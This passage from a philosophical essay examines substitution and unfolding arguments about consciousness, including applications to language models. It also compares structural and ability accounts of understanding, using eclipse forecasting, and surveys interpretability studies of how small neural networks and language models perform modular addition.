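3. If two systems have the same input-output function, no experiment can tell them apart without measuring their internal workings.
4. Researchers can't assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because they are trying to find out how the brain produces consciousness.

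They conclude that these theories are either false or untestable. If a theory allows that the unfolded network can be conscious, then feedback isn't necessary for consciousness and the theory is false. If it rules this out, no experiment can support that claim and the theory is untestable.

The second premise relies on theorems showing that, with enough units, both feed-forward networks and networks with feedback can approximate any input-output function as closely as we like. Suppose surgeons replace the looped circuits that process sound in someone's brain with a feed-forward implant that sends the same signals to the rest of the brain. The patient will still say "I understand what you are saying" and will do as well as before on every hearing test. A theory that requires feedback implies either that this person still hears, or that they hear nothing and no test will ever reveal it.

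Doerig and colleagues also use the construction in reverse. They insert a highly integrated device halfway through a feed-forward network to scramble the signals, then add layers that unscramble them. The outputs don't change, but Φ can be as high as we like. IIT also specifies which structures produce which experiences, so in principle someone could build a network that reports seeing a cat but, according to IIT, experiences the smell of ham.

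Doerig and colleagues exempt functionalist theories from the unfolding argument. Global workspace theory, for instance, holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. They sketch a feed-forward network that does this by copying the information from layer to layer so that other processes can use it. *When philosophical nuance matters* replies that IIT and recurrent processing theory also allow any material to be conscious if it has the right abstract network structure. These two theories may therefore count as functionalist theories that describe function in finer detail. If so, the unfolding argument counts only against forms of functionalism that include the wiring in a system's function.

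### Are reports the only evidence?

Critics have also attacked the assumption that reports must remain the only evidence. People first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with felt warmth, and later used thermometers to correct the feeling. Consciousness researchers have begun to do something similar in experiments described in *Falsification and consciousness* (Kleiner and Hoel, 2020). They find an involuntary eye movement that accompanies a certain report, then rely on the eye movement instead of asking. A supporter of IIT could test Φ in people, whose reports we have good reason to trust, and then apply it to systems whose reports are harder to interpret. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* proposes this approach for animals and computers, to the extent that evidence from human brains supports the theory.

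This reply answers the charge that IIT is untestable well, since finding higher Φ in dreamless sleep than in waking life would count against the theory. It gives weaker support to the claim that consciousness depends on causal structure, because waking brains also do more than sleeping ones. Doerig and colleagues suggest that waking brains have high Φ because a brain has to fit inside a skull, and integration lets it process information with fewer neurons. Φ could then be a reliable sign of consciousness in humans without being what consciousness consists in. These two hypotheses imply different things about the consciousness of a patient with the implant, but the patient would say the same things under either. Functionalists face the same problem, because the patient's reports would show that feedback is unnecessary for consciousness only if we could trust reports from someone with such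 an implant.

Other defenders of IIT appeal to first-person experience, from which the theory takes its axioms. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, answer that IIT separates experience from everything measurable and so leaves it with no effects. They argue that we then couldn't trust reports of experience, including those that support the axioms. This goes too far, because an integrated structure may cause our reports even if a different structure could cause the same reports in another system. Similarly, a battery can power a lamp even if mains power would produce the same light.

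Kleiner and Hoel argue that the difficulty extends well beyond IIT. On their account, testing a theory of consciousness means comparing a prediction with an inference. The theory predicts an experience from data about a system's internal workings, and the experimenter infers an experience from the system's reports or other behaviour. For a set of data *o*, the theory fails if

*inf(o) ∉ pred(o),*

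that is, if the inferred experience is not among the predicted ones. If we substitute a system that gives the same reports but has different internal workings, the inference stays the same. If the theory now predicts an incompatible experience, it must conflict with the inference in at least one of the two cases. Kleiner and Hoel prove that if internal data can vary independently of reports, such a substitution exists for every possible report. They conclude that either every inference from reports is wrong or the theory is already false. A behaviourist theory avoids this because its predictions always change with the reports, but for the same reason no experiment could ever count against it.

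The proof assumes that a given report supports the same inference whatever system produced it. A supporter of IIT can deny this and say that "I see a cat" is good evidence from a person and poor evidence from an unfolded network. The inference would then be right about the person and wrong about the network, and the theory would survive. But this defence is circular unless the reason for distrusting the network comes from outside IIT. Most people think they have such a reason for a lookup table, but it is much harder to find one for a chain of gates that goes through the same steps as the loop in the same order.

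### A computer that simulates a network

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, apply IIT to a different kind of pair. One is a small network of simple on-off units, and the other is a basic stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in memory and simulates the network exactly. They find that by IIT's standards the two don't have the same experience, and that this doesn't depend on what function the network computes. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives the figures for one such network, called PQRS. It has a Φ of 391.25, while the computer that simulates it has 117 units and a Φ of less than 6. (The unit is the "ibit", which differs from the ordinary bit of information theory.)

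The difference comes from the hardware, because a computer's circuits are wired to fetch and carry out instructions, and this wiring stays the same whatever the program simulates. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer might simulate our behaviour, and possibly even the neurons in our brains, without having our experience. This is consistent with Searle's view of the brain simulator, but IIT also specifies what kind of machine would be conscious. According to *What we are is more than what we do*, an artificial silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious in the same sense as we are. Under IIT, Chalmers's silicon brain could therefore be conscious, provided the chips preserve that structure, even though a program that simulates every neuron would not be.

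Kanai and Ma (2026) defend functionalism in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*. They had earlier proposed treating two internal states as the same if they would produce the same outputs for every possible sequence of future inputs. On that definition, the unit that tracks odd numbers has just the two states of Block's odd-even machine, whatever its internal workings. They now consider this inadequate for consciousness, because it can't distinguish a network with feedback from an unfolded network or lookup table with the same complete behaviour. They want to compare what happens when someone interferes with the internal parts as well. They argue that if consciousness depends on this kind of organisation, a simulation that has all of it is conscious.

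Kanai and Ma say that anyone who denies consciousness to a simulation has to identify a relevant structure that it lacks. Findlay and colleagues identify a structure, so the disagreement is about whether it is relevant. Calculating Φ can't settle this, because the Φ values for PQRS and the computer describe their causal structures, and only someone who already accepts IIT has reason to read them as amounts of consciousness.

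### Substitution and language models

Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, uses substitution to argue that current language models are not conscious. A model in ordinary use computes a fixed function of the text it receives. A very wide network with a single layer of units between input and output could match that function as closely as we like, and a lookup table could match the network. Hoel argues that only a purely behavioural theory could count the table as conscious, and he rejects such theories as trivial because nothing could falsify them. Any other theory that counts the model as conscious must rely on something the table lacks, such as many layers of processing. But the number of layers can change while the outputs stay the same, so he concludes that substitution has already falsified that theory.

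The last step is open to an objection. A lookup table that matches a language model might print that it is conscious. A theory that denies this conflicts with the table's report, and Hoel counts such conflicts as falsification. But he also holds that the table isn't conscious, which means the theory is right and the report is wrong. His argument may show that we couldn't test such a theory on language models, but a model could be conscious even if no one could test the theory that it is. Hoel acknowledges that he assumes trivial theories are false because otherwise there would be no scientifically informative theory of consciousness. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (Hoel, 2026) makes the weaker claim that lookup tables have "minimal potential for consciousness" and proposes designing AI systems to be as close to them as possible.

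The substitution argument also seems to count against human consciousness, since Block's programmers could in principle write a table that reproduces Aunt Bertha's responses. Hoel replies that it is unclear whether a human brain has a well-defined function to copy, whereas known methods could convert a language model into such a table one step at a time. He also argues that people never stop learning. A fixed table always gives the same output for the same input, but someone who hears a question twice may answer differently because hearing it the first time changed them. A language model can also answer differently the second time, but Hoel says this is only because its input now includes the earlier conversation.

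Block's machine is a problem for this proposal. Every remark moves it to a new place in its tree, so it can answer a repeated question differently, but few people would say that it learns. Hoel could reply that its place in the tree is only a stored record of the conversation, and he suggests that genuine learning may not depend on a memory that a system reads and writes separately. But if a learner differs from a machine with a stored record only in the physical form of its memory, the machine could match the learner's behaviour exactly. The substitution argument would then apply to Hoel's own theory.

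Hoel also suggests that language models adapt poorly to new situations because they lack consciousness, and he connects this lack with their inability to keep learning. Continual learning could matter for understanding even if consciousness doesn't, since a pupil who forgets every correction overnight has a weaker grasp of a subject than one who remembers. But the two pupils' answers would eventually differ, as the two adders' answers do when the numbers get longer.

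## Accounts that place understanding in an internal model

A pupil could remember every correction and still have only a long list of separate truths. Many philosophers think understanding also requires a grasp of how those truths depend on one another. On a structural account, this grasp is an internal model whose parts depend on one another as the facts do, while on an ability account it is a matter of what the person can do, whatever goes on inside them.

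Eclipse prediction is a convenient test case for these accounts. At every new moon, the Moon lies roughly between the Earth and the Sun, but its shadow usually misses the Earth because its orbit is tilted about five degrees from the plane of the Earth's orbit. A solar eclipse happens only when the new moon falls near a node, one of the two points where the Moon's orbit crosses that plane. Suppose one forecaster, the almanac reader, knows none of this but has a list of the roughly 2,400 solar eclipses due in the next thousand years. Another, the modeller, tracks the positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon and works out when they will line up. Both give the same date for the next eclipse.

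### Grasping a connection

Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues that a person cannot come to grasp something just by accepting more claims about it. He imagines that the gauges in his car go dead and a mechanic blames the ignition switch. He has excellent reason to believe the mechanic, but no idea how a bad switch could cause this. Similarly, a student may accept a teacher's word for every step of a proof, and for how each step supports the next, without seeing why the theorem is true.

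Following the philosopher James Woodward, Grimm suggests that the almanac reader lacks the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The almanac reader could memorise the sentence "solar eclipses happen when the new moon falls near a node", but only the modeller can work out that if the Moon's orbit had no tilt, there would be an eclipse at every new moon, twelve or thirteen times a year. She can also work out that if the Moon were one and a half times as far away, it would look too small to cover the Sun, and there would be no total eclipses.

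A reviewer objected that the driver already understands that the gauges would have worked if the switch had been good. Grimm is sympathetic, and suggests that meaningfully accepting a "because" claim may take a little of the same ability. Grasp would then come in degrees and be a richer kind of belief rather than an alternative to it. He compares this to the difference between believing that 2 + 2 = 4 on someone's authority and seeing that it must be true.

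The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes later work in which Grimm compares what a person grasps to a map of variables joined by arrows. The map is "mobile" because a change to one variable changes others, and a person who grasps it can follow those changes. The encyclopedia also reports John Greco's distinction between the thing someone understands and the representation that helps them understand it. A visitor uses a map of Manhattan to understand the streets, and the modeller uses her model to understand eclipses.

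Some philosophers doubt that grasp involves any special ability. Emily Sullivan points out that you must be able to notice if a traffic light is green even to know that it is red. She is right that ordinary knowledge requires some sensitivity to how things might have been, but this sensitivity is not enough for grasp. Someone can track the colour of the light perfectly and have no idea what would happen to the traffic if it stayed red all day.

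### Four conditions on a model

Freeborn turns the idea of an internal model into a definition that could apply to people, machines or organisations. An agent *S* systematically understands a property *p* of a target system *T* insofar as:

1. *S* contains a subsystem *M* that functions as an adequate model of some aspect of *T*.
2. *M* systematically tracks *p* without memorising it.
3. Suitable "bridge principles" connect the terms of *M* to those of *T*.
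4. *S* can use *M* to derive certain properties of *p*, at least approximately.

He calls the understanding structural when *M* tracks *p* through a mapping that preserves the relevant relations in *T*. For the modeller, let *h* be the mapping from the real positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon to her representation of them. If *x* is today's arrangement, the mapping preserves the way one day leads to the next when

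*h(next day in T from x) = next day in M from h(x).*

She gets the same result whether she waits a day and then records the positions, or records them today and moves her model forward a day. The mapping can ignore anything that makes no difference to *p*, such as the Moon's craters. Freeborn offers this as a deliberately thin account of one kind of understanding, and doesn't claim to analyse what the word ordinarily means.

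The first condition excludes a forecaster who has no model and phones an astronomer. The model can be inaccurate in some respects, but it has to predict well enough, and it has to do so because it represents something real about the target. How much this condition excludes depends on what counts as part of the agent. Freeborn allows a model to be spread over many parts, as in a honeybee colony. The angle and duration of a returning bee's dance indicate where the nectar is, and other bees in effect average several dances, although no single bee can do the trigonometry. By the same reasoning, the forecaster and the astronomer together might understand eclipses, but this doesn't tell us whether the forecaster alone does.

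The second condition excludes the almanac. Structure alone would not, because the almanac's dates have the same order and intervals as the eclipses. Freeborn suggests two ways to tell whether a system is merely memorising.

The first is to change something that makes no difference to *p* and check that the answer stays the same. If *ω* is a situation, *π* is a change of this kind and *p̂* is the system's answer, then

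*p̂(S, ω) ≈ p̂(S, π(ω)).*

For example, if we identified a day by the positions of the Sun and Moon in the sky instead of by its date, the modeller could still say whether there would be an eclipse, but the almanac reader could not.

The second test is compression. Let *L(D)* be the length of a plain list of the data, *L(H)* the length of a hypothesis, and *L(D | H)* the length of whatever we must add to recover the data from the hypothesis. The hypothesis captures a pattern only if

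*L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D).*

Babylonian astronomers found a pattern of this kind. Eclipses tend to recur after 223 lunar months, or about 18 years and 11 days, so the total eclipse of August 1999 recurred in August 2017. With this rule, about 40 dates and a list of exceptions could replace most of the almanac. By Freeborn's standard, someone who uses the rule has some understanding of when eclipses happen. But the rule doesn't explain why each series of eclipses dies out after about thirteen centuries. The modeller can explain that a series ends because the new moon shifts by about half a degree relative to the node at each repetition.

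The third condition excludes a mechanism that has the right structure but no connection to the sky, such as a clockwork toy whose three balls happen to move in the right proportions. Freeborn requires the connections to be in place beforehand, to work automatically and to belong to the system's own competence. This rules out Putnam's way of finding a program in a rock, since Putnam chose his labels afterwards. Freeborn assumes that physical states can be about things because of the roles they play in prediction, explanation and action, and he doesn't try to explain what makes a model about anything.

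The fourth condition concerns whether the model is used. A forecaster's brain might contain a perfect model of the orbits that has no influence on what she says, so that she only guesses at dates. A neuroscientist with a good enough scanner could read the date of the next eclipse from her brain. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), describe a similar case, in which someone whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation keeps misapplying it. We would hesitate to say that either person understands. On Freeborn's account, the neuroscientist's reading is evidence of what the forecaster's brain contains, not an exercise of her own ability.

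That seems the right verdict, but it makes an ability part of the structural account. It also raises the same problem that Block's idea of a capacity raised for the adders. A drunk forecaster would still understand eclipses, but if this forecaster needed surgery to connect the model to the rest of her brain, it is less clear whether the surgeon would be restoring her understanding or giving it to her.

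### Understanding as ability

Perhaps the abilities are all that understanding requires. Alison Hills lists what someone can do who understands why something is so. If *p* is the fact and *q* is the reason for it, that person can:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why *p*;
2. explain why *p* in their own words;
3. infer *p* from *q*;
4. infer a similar fact, *p′*, from a similar reason, *q′*;
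5. start from *p* and give *q* as the explanation;
6. start from *p′* and give *q′* as the explanation.

Suppose *p* is that the Sun will go dark next Tuesday, and *q* is that the new moon will fall near a node. Then *p′* could be that the Moon will go dark two weeks later, and *q′* that the full moon will fall near the other node. The fourth and sixth abilities rule out memorised explanations, because someone who has only learned the sentence about new moons can't adapt it to full moons. Hills describes this as cognitive control, an ability to manipulate the reason and the fact it explains, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. None of the six abilities is described in terms of an internal model.

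Almost every account of understanding gives abilities a role, but often as a symptom. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove (2021), in *The Mark of Understanding*, argue that abilities are the mark of understanding, the feature that makes something a case of it. On their view, saying that someone understands a thing always means saying that they have a set of relevant abilities, which varies with the thing and the context. One of their examples of why understanding matters is the proof that four colours are enough for any map, which relied on extensive checking by computer. The mathematician Frank Bonsall complained that nobody could get personal understanding from an argument partly hidden in a box. If Delarivière and Van Kerkhove are right, a mathematician who doesn't understand the proof lacks some set of abilities, perhaps including being able to say which steps would fail for a map on a different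 surface.

They prefer to explain understanding by abilities rather than by feelings, which people rightly distrust, or by mental states, which they say we can neither discern nor value directly. The difficulty of discerning mental states is a weak reason, because it concerns only how we find out about understanding. The point about value is stronger, because if two forecasters could answer every question about eclipses equally well, it is hard to see why anyone who wanted answers should prefer the one with a model. But two things can be equally useful and still differ, as a real banknote differs from a forgery that every shop accepts.

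### Understanding as useful compression

Daniel Wilkenfeld combines the two approaches. Roughly, he holds that one person understands something better than another, in a given context, to the extent that the first person can generate more useful information about it from an accurate and more compact representation. Chen and colleagues classify this as a hybrid view because generating information is an ability and compactness is a feature of the representation.

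The view ranks the forecasters plausibly. The almanac reader has a long list that gives only dates. The Babylonian rule is much shorter and gives most of the same dates. The modeller's figures for the orbits are also short, and from them she can work out where the shadow will fall and how long the darkness will last. Someone who knew Newton's law of gravitation could also derive the slow movement of the nodes, which the modeller has to take as given.

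Simply counting storage would give the wrong result, though. If the modeller memorises the next fifty eclipse dates, she has more in her head but doesn't understand eclipses any less. Wilkenfeld could answer that we should measure only what she needs to generate the information. A more serious difficulty is that ordinary file compression can shrink the almanac because most years in a century begin with the same two digits. The smaller file generates the same dates, yet nobody would say that it captures more about eclipses.

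Freeborn can answer this because he treats compression as necessary but not sufficient for understanding. The compressed description must also capture regularities in the target that persist across data sets. His own example of compression that fails to do this is a program that sorts pictures by their backgrounds, which happened to match the correct labels in its training examples. The repeated digits come from the way we write dates and have nothing to do with the Moon. But to rule them out, we have to compare the representation with the target's structure, so the compression view needs the structural account's central idea.

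### Two models that give the same answers

A model in which the Sun circles the Earth can give the same eclipse dates as one in which the Earth circles the Sun, because an eclipse depends only on the relative positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon. Both models then preserve the relations that matter for eclipses, so by Freeborn's definition, both modellers understand when eclipses happen.

Someone might object that a person who believes the Sun goes round the Earth understands nothing about the matter. Chen and colleagues describe a related debate about scientific idealisations such as frictionless planes. Some philosophers say these show that understanding doesn't require truth, while others reply that when an idealisation helps, it is never because of the part that is false. Both sides can accept Freeborn's verdict here, because the false belief about which body moves contributes nothing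 to predicting the eclipse dates.

Whether someone counts as understanding a subject depends on which property of it we ask about. Ptolemy's second-century model of the Moon predicts eclipses fairly well but implies that the half Moon should sometimes look nearly twice as wide as the full Moon. A forecaster who relied on it would understand something about when eclipses happen but be quite wrong about the Moon's distance.

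Freeborn constructs a similar pair for Mars, using a small set of Tycho Brahe's observations and two neural networks, programs that adjust many internal numbers to fit data. One network fits a curve to the planet's position in the sky on each date. The other works out where the Earth and Mars are on their orbits and derives the position from that. Both predict the position with some success, but only the second contains a figure for how far the orbit departs from a circle: 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. Freeborn designed this network to look for an ellipse, so he concedes that how much of the credit belongs to what it learned is debatable. Still, the pair shows that we can't use a system's answers about one property of Mars to determine which properties it understands.

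### Is structure part of understanding, or only its best explanation?

Chen and colleagues imagine two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a finite set of measurements, while EQUATION computes

*d = ½gt²,*

which ignores air resistance. On a particular test, LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76 per cent. Dr Benchmark thinks that performance is at least part of what understanding is, so LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Dr Decode thinks that performance is only indirect evidence, and that EQUATION understands better because it represents how distance depends on time. They agree on all the facts about both systems.

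A supporter of the ability view does not have to agree with Dr Benchmark. EQUATION has an ability that LOOK-UP lacks, because it can give answers for times that are not in the table. This is a good reply about any table that someone might really make, but as with the adders, the table's maker can always add more entries.

Suppose an almanac, as impossibly large as Block's conversation table, contained the modeller's answers to every question about eclipses, including all of Hills's similar cases. If understanding is only the ability to give such answers, then the almanac, or the almanac together with its reader, would understand eclipses. Anyone who denies that either would understand them must hold that the modeller's understanding consists partly in something inside her.

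Supporters of the ability view can accept this result and still explain why models seem so important. They hold that understanding is the ability itself, and that the model explains how a system has that ability. No system of practical size could answer so many questions without a model, so a flexible ability is excellent evidence of one.

However, inferring an internal model from an ability can be a mistake. Freeborn says that a physicist who catches a ball must have an implicit mental model of its path. Some psychologists have proposed instead that fielders run so that the ball appears to rise at a steady rate, which takes them to the right place without their having to predict where it will land. If so, they can catch well with no model of the ball's path. But they would be much worse at saying where the ball would have landed if the wind had dropped, and the ability to answer questions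 like that makes a model likely.

There is also a positive reason to count structure as part of understanding. Chen and colleagues note that philosophers often start from the idea that to understand is to see how things hang together. The modeller's answers depend on a few shared figures, so if she revises her figure for the tilt of the Moon's orbit, thousands of dates and explanations change with it. The answers in the vast almanac are consistent with one another only because somebody, or some accident, made them so. The almanac therefore seems to lack something that belongs to understanding, though this won't persuade someone who thinks that hanging together is just a matter of consistent answers.

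Researchers in artificial intelligence make both assumptions. According to Chen and colleagues, they usually measure understanding by performance on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, which suits an ability account. But they rarely treat the score as the understanding itself. They infer abilities that go well beyond the test problems, and they add unfamiliar cases to see whether a system can generalise. Other researchers try to decode a system's internal states, which suits a structural account, although Chen and colleagues warn that these methods work only under limited conditions and can be unreliable.

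A test's assumption can also hold for people but fail for machines. A high score on the bar exam is good evidence that a law student understands the law, because students who do well usually have the relevant knowledge and can apply it elsewhere. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4 could score in the top 10 per cent, but point out that this might not reflect the ability to generalise that the exam detects in people. They don't endorse any one account of understanding. Some researchers also require the right history or conscious experience for understanding, and Chen and colleagues treat these as conditions that either account could include.

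The two approaches may be closer in practice than in theory. To design a good test of generalisation, a researcher has to decide which features of a problem matter and which changes should leave the answer the same, and this already involves a view of the target's structure. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the two accounts therefore converge.

### A form of functionalism?

Freeborn's account looks functionalist in most respects. It allows neurons, silicon or a whole organisation to contain the model, and it requires the model to play a causal role in producing answers. Without the causal requirement, the account would be a rival to functionalism, because a perfect model of the Solar System locked in a museum cupboard would qualify by its structure alone.

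A structural account also helps functionalists with the problem of how much detail two systems must have in common. For understanding eclipses, the relevant detail is whatever corresponds to the tilt, the nodes and the phases of the Moon. Differences between nerve cells don't matter unless they affect those relations. Feedback doesn't matter in itself either, so the account gives no reason to credit the looped odd-even unit with more understanding than the chain of gates that replaces it.

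But the structural account also requires the model to match its target, which functional organisation alone can't ensure. An exact duplicate of the modeller, on a planet whose moon follows a different orbit, would have the same organisation and give the same answer to every question, but her answers about the eclipses she can see would be wrong. By Freeborn's definition, the duplicate doesn't understand her local eclipses, although the modeller understands hers. A functionalist can reply that both have the same grasp but only the modeller is in the place it fits, much as two people can hold the same belief on different days and only one of them be right. Whether that reply works depends on whether the duplicate's model is about the moon above her, which in turn depends on what makes a model about one thing rather than another.

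## What is found inside networks that give the same answers

Researchers can look for an internal model directly in artificial neural networks. These networks consist of simple units, usually in layers, that pass numbers to one another along connections. Each connection has a weight, which sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Engineers choose the examples but not the method the network learns for producing its answers, so two networks can learn to give the same answers in different ways. Anyone with a copy of a network can read every weight, or change one and see what happens. Explaining what all the weights do together is much harder, and the results so far are clearest for very small networks.

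### Addition on a circle

Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. This is addition modulo 12, which means adding the numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small network adds modulo 113. The network was a transformer, like those behind language models, but with only one layer. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112.

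For 47 and 85 the right answer is 19, because 132 is 113 more than 19. The network gets there roughly as follows.

1. It places each number on a circle. The number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number. The network stores this position as cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and does the same for *b*.
2. It combines the two positions into the position of the sum, using the school identities

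   *cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)*

   *sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).*

3. It gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is 1 when *c* is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise.
4. It does all this for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the scores, and outputs the answer with the highest total.

With a single circle, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. For *k* = 14 alone, the right answer, 19, scores 1 and the wrong answer 27 scores 0.998. If all five circles count equally, 19 scores 5 and 27 scores about 1.4.

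The formula for the scores accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's actual scores. Interfering with the network gives better evidence. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than chance, but when they removed all the others, it did slightly better than before.

Early in training, the network relied on memorised answers, so it got every training pair right and most other pairs wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, it began to get nearly all the others right too, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the circular method had been developing gradually alongside the memorised answers, and that the jump came when training removed them. The early and late networks therefore give the same answers to the roughly 3,800 training pairs but produce them by different means.

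The late network fits Freeborn's idea of a model that preserves the relations in its target, because adding 1 to any number moves its point around the circle by the same angle. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies of modular addition in which networks arranged the numbers in a circle.

### The clock and the pizza

Networks that share this circle may still use it differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, the mechanism by which a transformer adjusts how much each part of its input affects the rest, and the other had its attention held constant. The researchers concluded that the transformers with ordinary attention used the method above, which they called the clock, and that those with constant attention used a method they called the pizza.

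The pizza method averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies close to the centre, in the direction of half past twelve. That is 15 degrees from the top, and doubling it gives 30 degrees, or one o'clock, which is the right answer. For a single circle, the two methods give an answer *c* these scores:

*clock: cos(w(a + b − c))*

*pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).*

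The extra factor shrinks as the two numbers get further apart on the circle. The pizza method fails for directly opposite numbers, because their midpoint is the centre whatever their sum is. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8. The network gets around this by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. With one circle left in place, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and with three it got 91.4 per cent.

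Zhong and colleagues had two main reasons for thinking the methods differ. First, when they isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75 per cent. Second, slightly changing the first number's stored position had nearly the same effect on that network's scores as slightly changing the second number's, but in the ordinary transformer the two effects were quite different.

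Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that the clock and the pizza are two different methods. They grouped the units that work at the same frequency and examined each group as a whole, including groups from a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, the first layer of units arranged the pairs of numbers in the same flat disc, with two dimensions capturing over 99 per cent of the variation. The clock network's units also responded to the distance between the two numbers, which had been thought to distinguish pizza networks. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed nearly the same pattern for both designs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock method Zhong and colleagues described is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

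They did find a different arrangement in a design that keeps the codes for the two numbers side by side. Its first layer places the pairs on a torus, the surface of a doughnut:

*(cos wa, sin wa, cos wb, sin wb).*

But adding the first coordinate to the third and the second to the fourth turns this torus into the disc, so they treat the disc as a flattened torus. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), which has some of the same authors, argues that clocks and pizzas both carry out an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Each group of units narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and the groups together leave only one.

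This criticism is convincing about the first layer, where the evidence is extensive, but it is less clear that there is only one algorithm. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) notes that many different circuits can implement the same algorithm, so a difference in wiring doesn't show that two networks use different algorithms. But a description as general as "narrow the answer down in several ways and combine the results" also covers methods that most people would count as different. Whether the clock and the pizza are one method or two depends partly on how much detail we include when describing them, a problem functionalists also faced.

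As with the adders, behavioural equivalence depends on what counts as output. A clock and a pizza that both add correctly are equivalent if the output is only the answer with the highest score, but not if it includes the scores. Zhong and colleagues could tell the two apart partly from their outputs in this second sense.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes the position of one pixel, including its distance from the centre, and outputs that pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture, which therefore shows all of the network's behaviour on that grid of pixels. Each hidden unit's activity can be drawn as a picture in the same way.

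One of the networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors looked at 15 pictures, chose those they liked, and got variations on them, with no particular target. Kumar and colleagues converted the network into a layered one that does exactly the same computation. They then gave a second network with the same architecture random weights and trained it in the conventional way to reproduce the picture, and the two skulls look identical.

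The networks have very different internal structures. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the two sides become symmetrical only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patches. Kumar and colleagues call the Picbreeder network's structure unified and factored, meaning that the network encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. They call the trained network's structure fractured and entangled.

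Altering a single weight also reveals the difference. In the Picbreeder network, changing one weight opens the skull's mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight smears or distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues chose which examples to print, though they tried to show both networks at their best and published the complete set. They analyse only three pictures in depth and present the work as a position paper about a toy problem.

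A network can also look disordered because of the method used to analyse it. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use nearly every frequency, unlike networks trained to add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the mathematical tool they used. Modulo 7, for example, every number except 0 is a power of 3 (2 is 3², 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵). We can therefore multiply 2 by 6 by adding the exponents 2 and 3, which gives 3⁵, or 5. When the analysis is done on the exponents instead of the numbers themselves, the multiplication network looks as tidy as the addition network.

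Kumar and colleagues anticipate a version of this objection. They looked at the trained skull network's activity along other axes and changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still produced disorder, and the Picbreeder network still produced sensible variations. This makes a hidden order less likely but can't rule one out, because the right description may be one that nobody has tried.

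Kumar and colleagues argue that, because learning works by changing weights, the effects of small weight changes determine what a network can easily learn next. An ability theorist may therefore have a reason to care what a network does after someone alters its weights. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this by retraining the networks on only part of a picture, such as the area around the skull's mouth, first to open the mouth and then to close it. After 30 such cycles, the Picbreeder skull was largely intact, while the conventionally trained one had decayed in areas not included in the retraining.

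The advantage disappeared when the networks were retrained to add an arbitrary X to one side of the face, which suggests that a good organisation helps only with changes that suit it. Adding spare units to the Picbreeder networks made them forget more, although they still drew the same pictures at the start. Most of the target pictures came from altering the Picbreeder networks themselves, an obvious source of bias. Lehman and Stanley therefore tried an open mouth and a smaller nose made by an image editor. The advantage remained, though not every edited target worked equally well. Both also co-wrote the original skull study, so this work usefully extends it but does not independently replicate it.

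### How a language model adds

Language models are far larger, and nobody has a complete account of how one works. Arithmetic is one of the few tasks where researchers have made much progress in explaining what the models do. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues examined several models that could do short sums and found what they call a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general procedure or a table of memorised answers. Many units each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range, and raise the scores of the answers that fit. Together these units usually favour the right number, although no single one is reliable.

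Other researchers found more order in similar models. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark report that the models represent numbers on a helix and add them with something like the clock method. The two accounts may be compatible, since a group of units with overlapping patterns could implement a rotation, but they suggest that neither is final.

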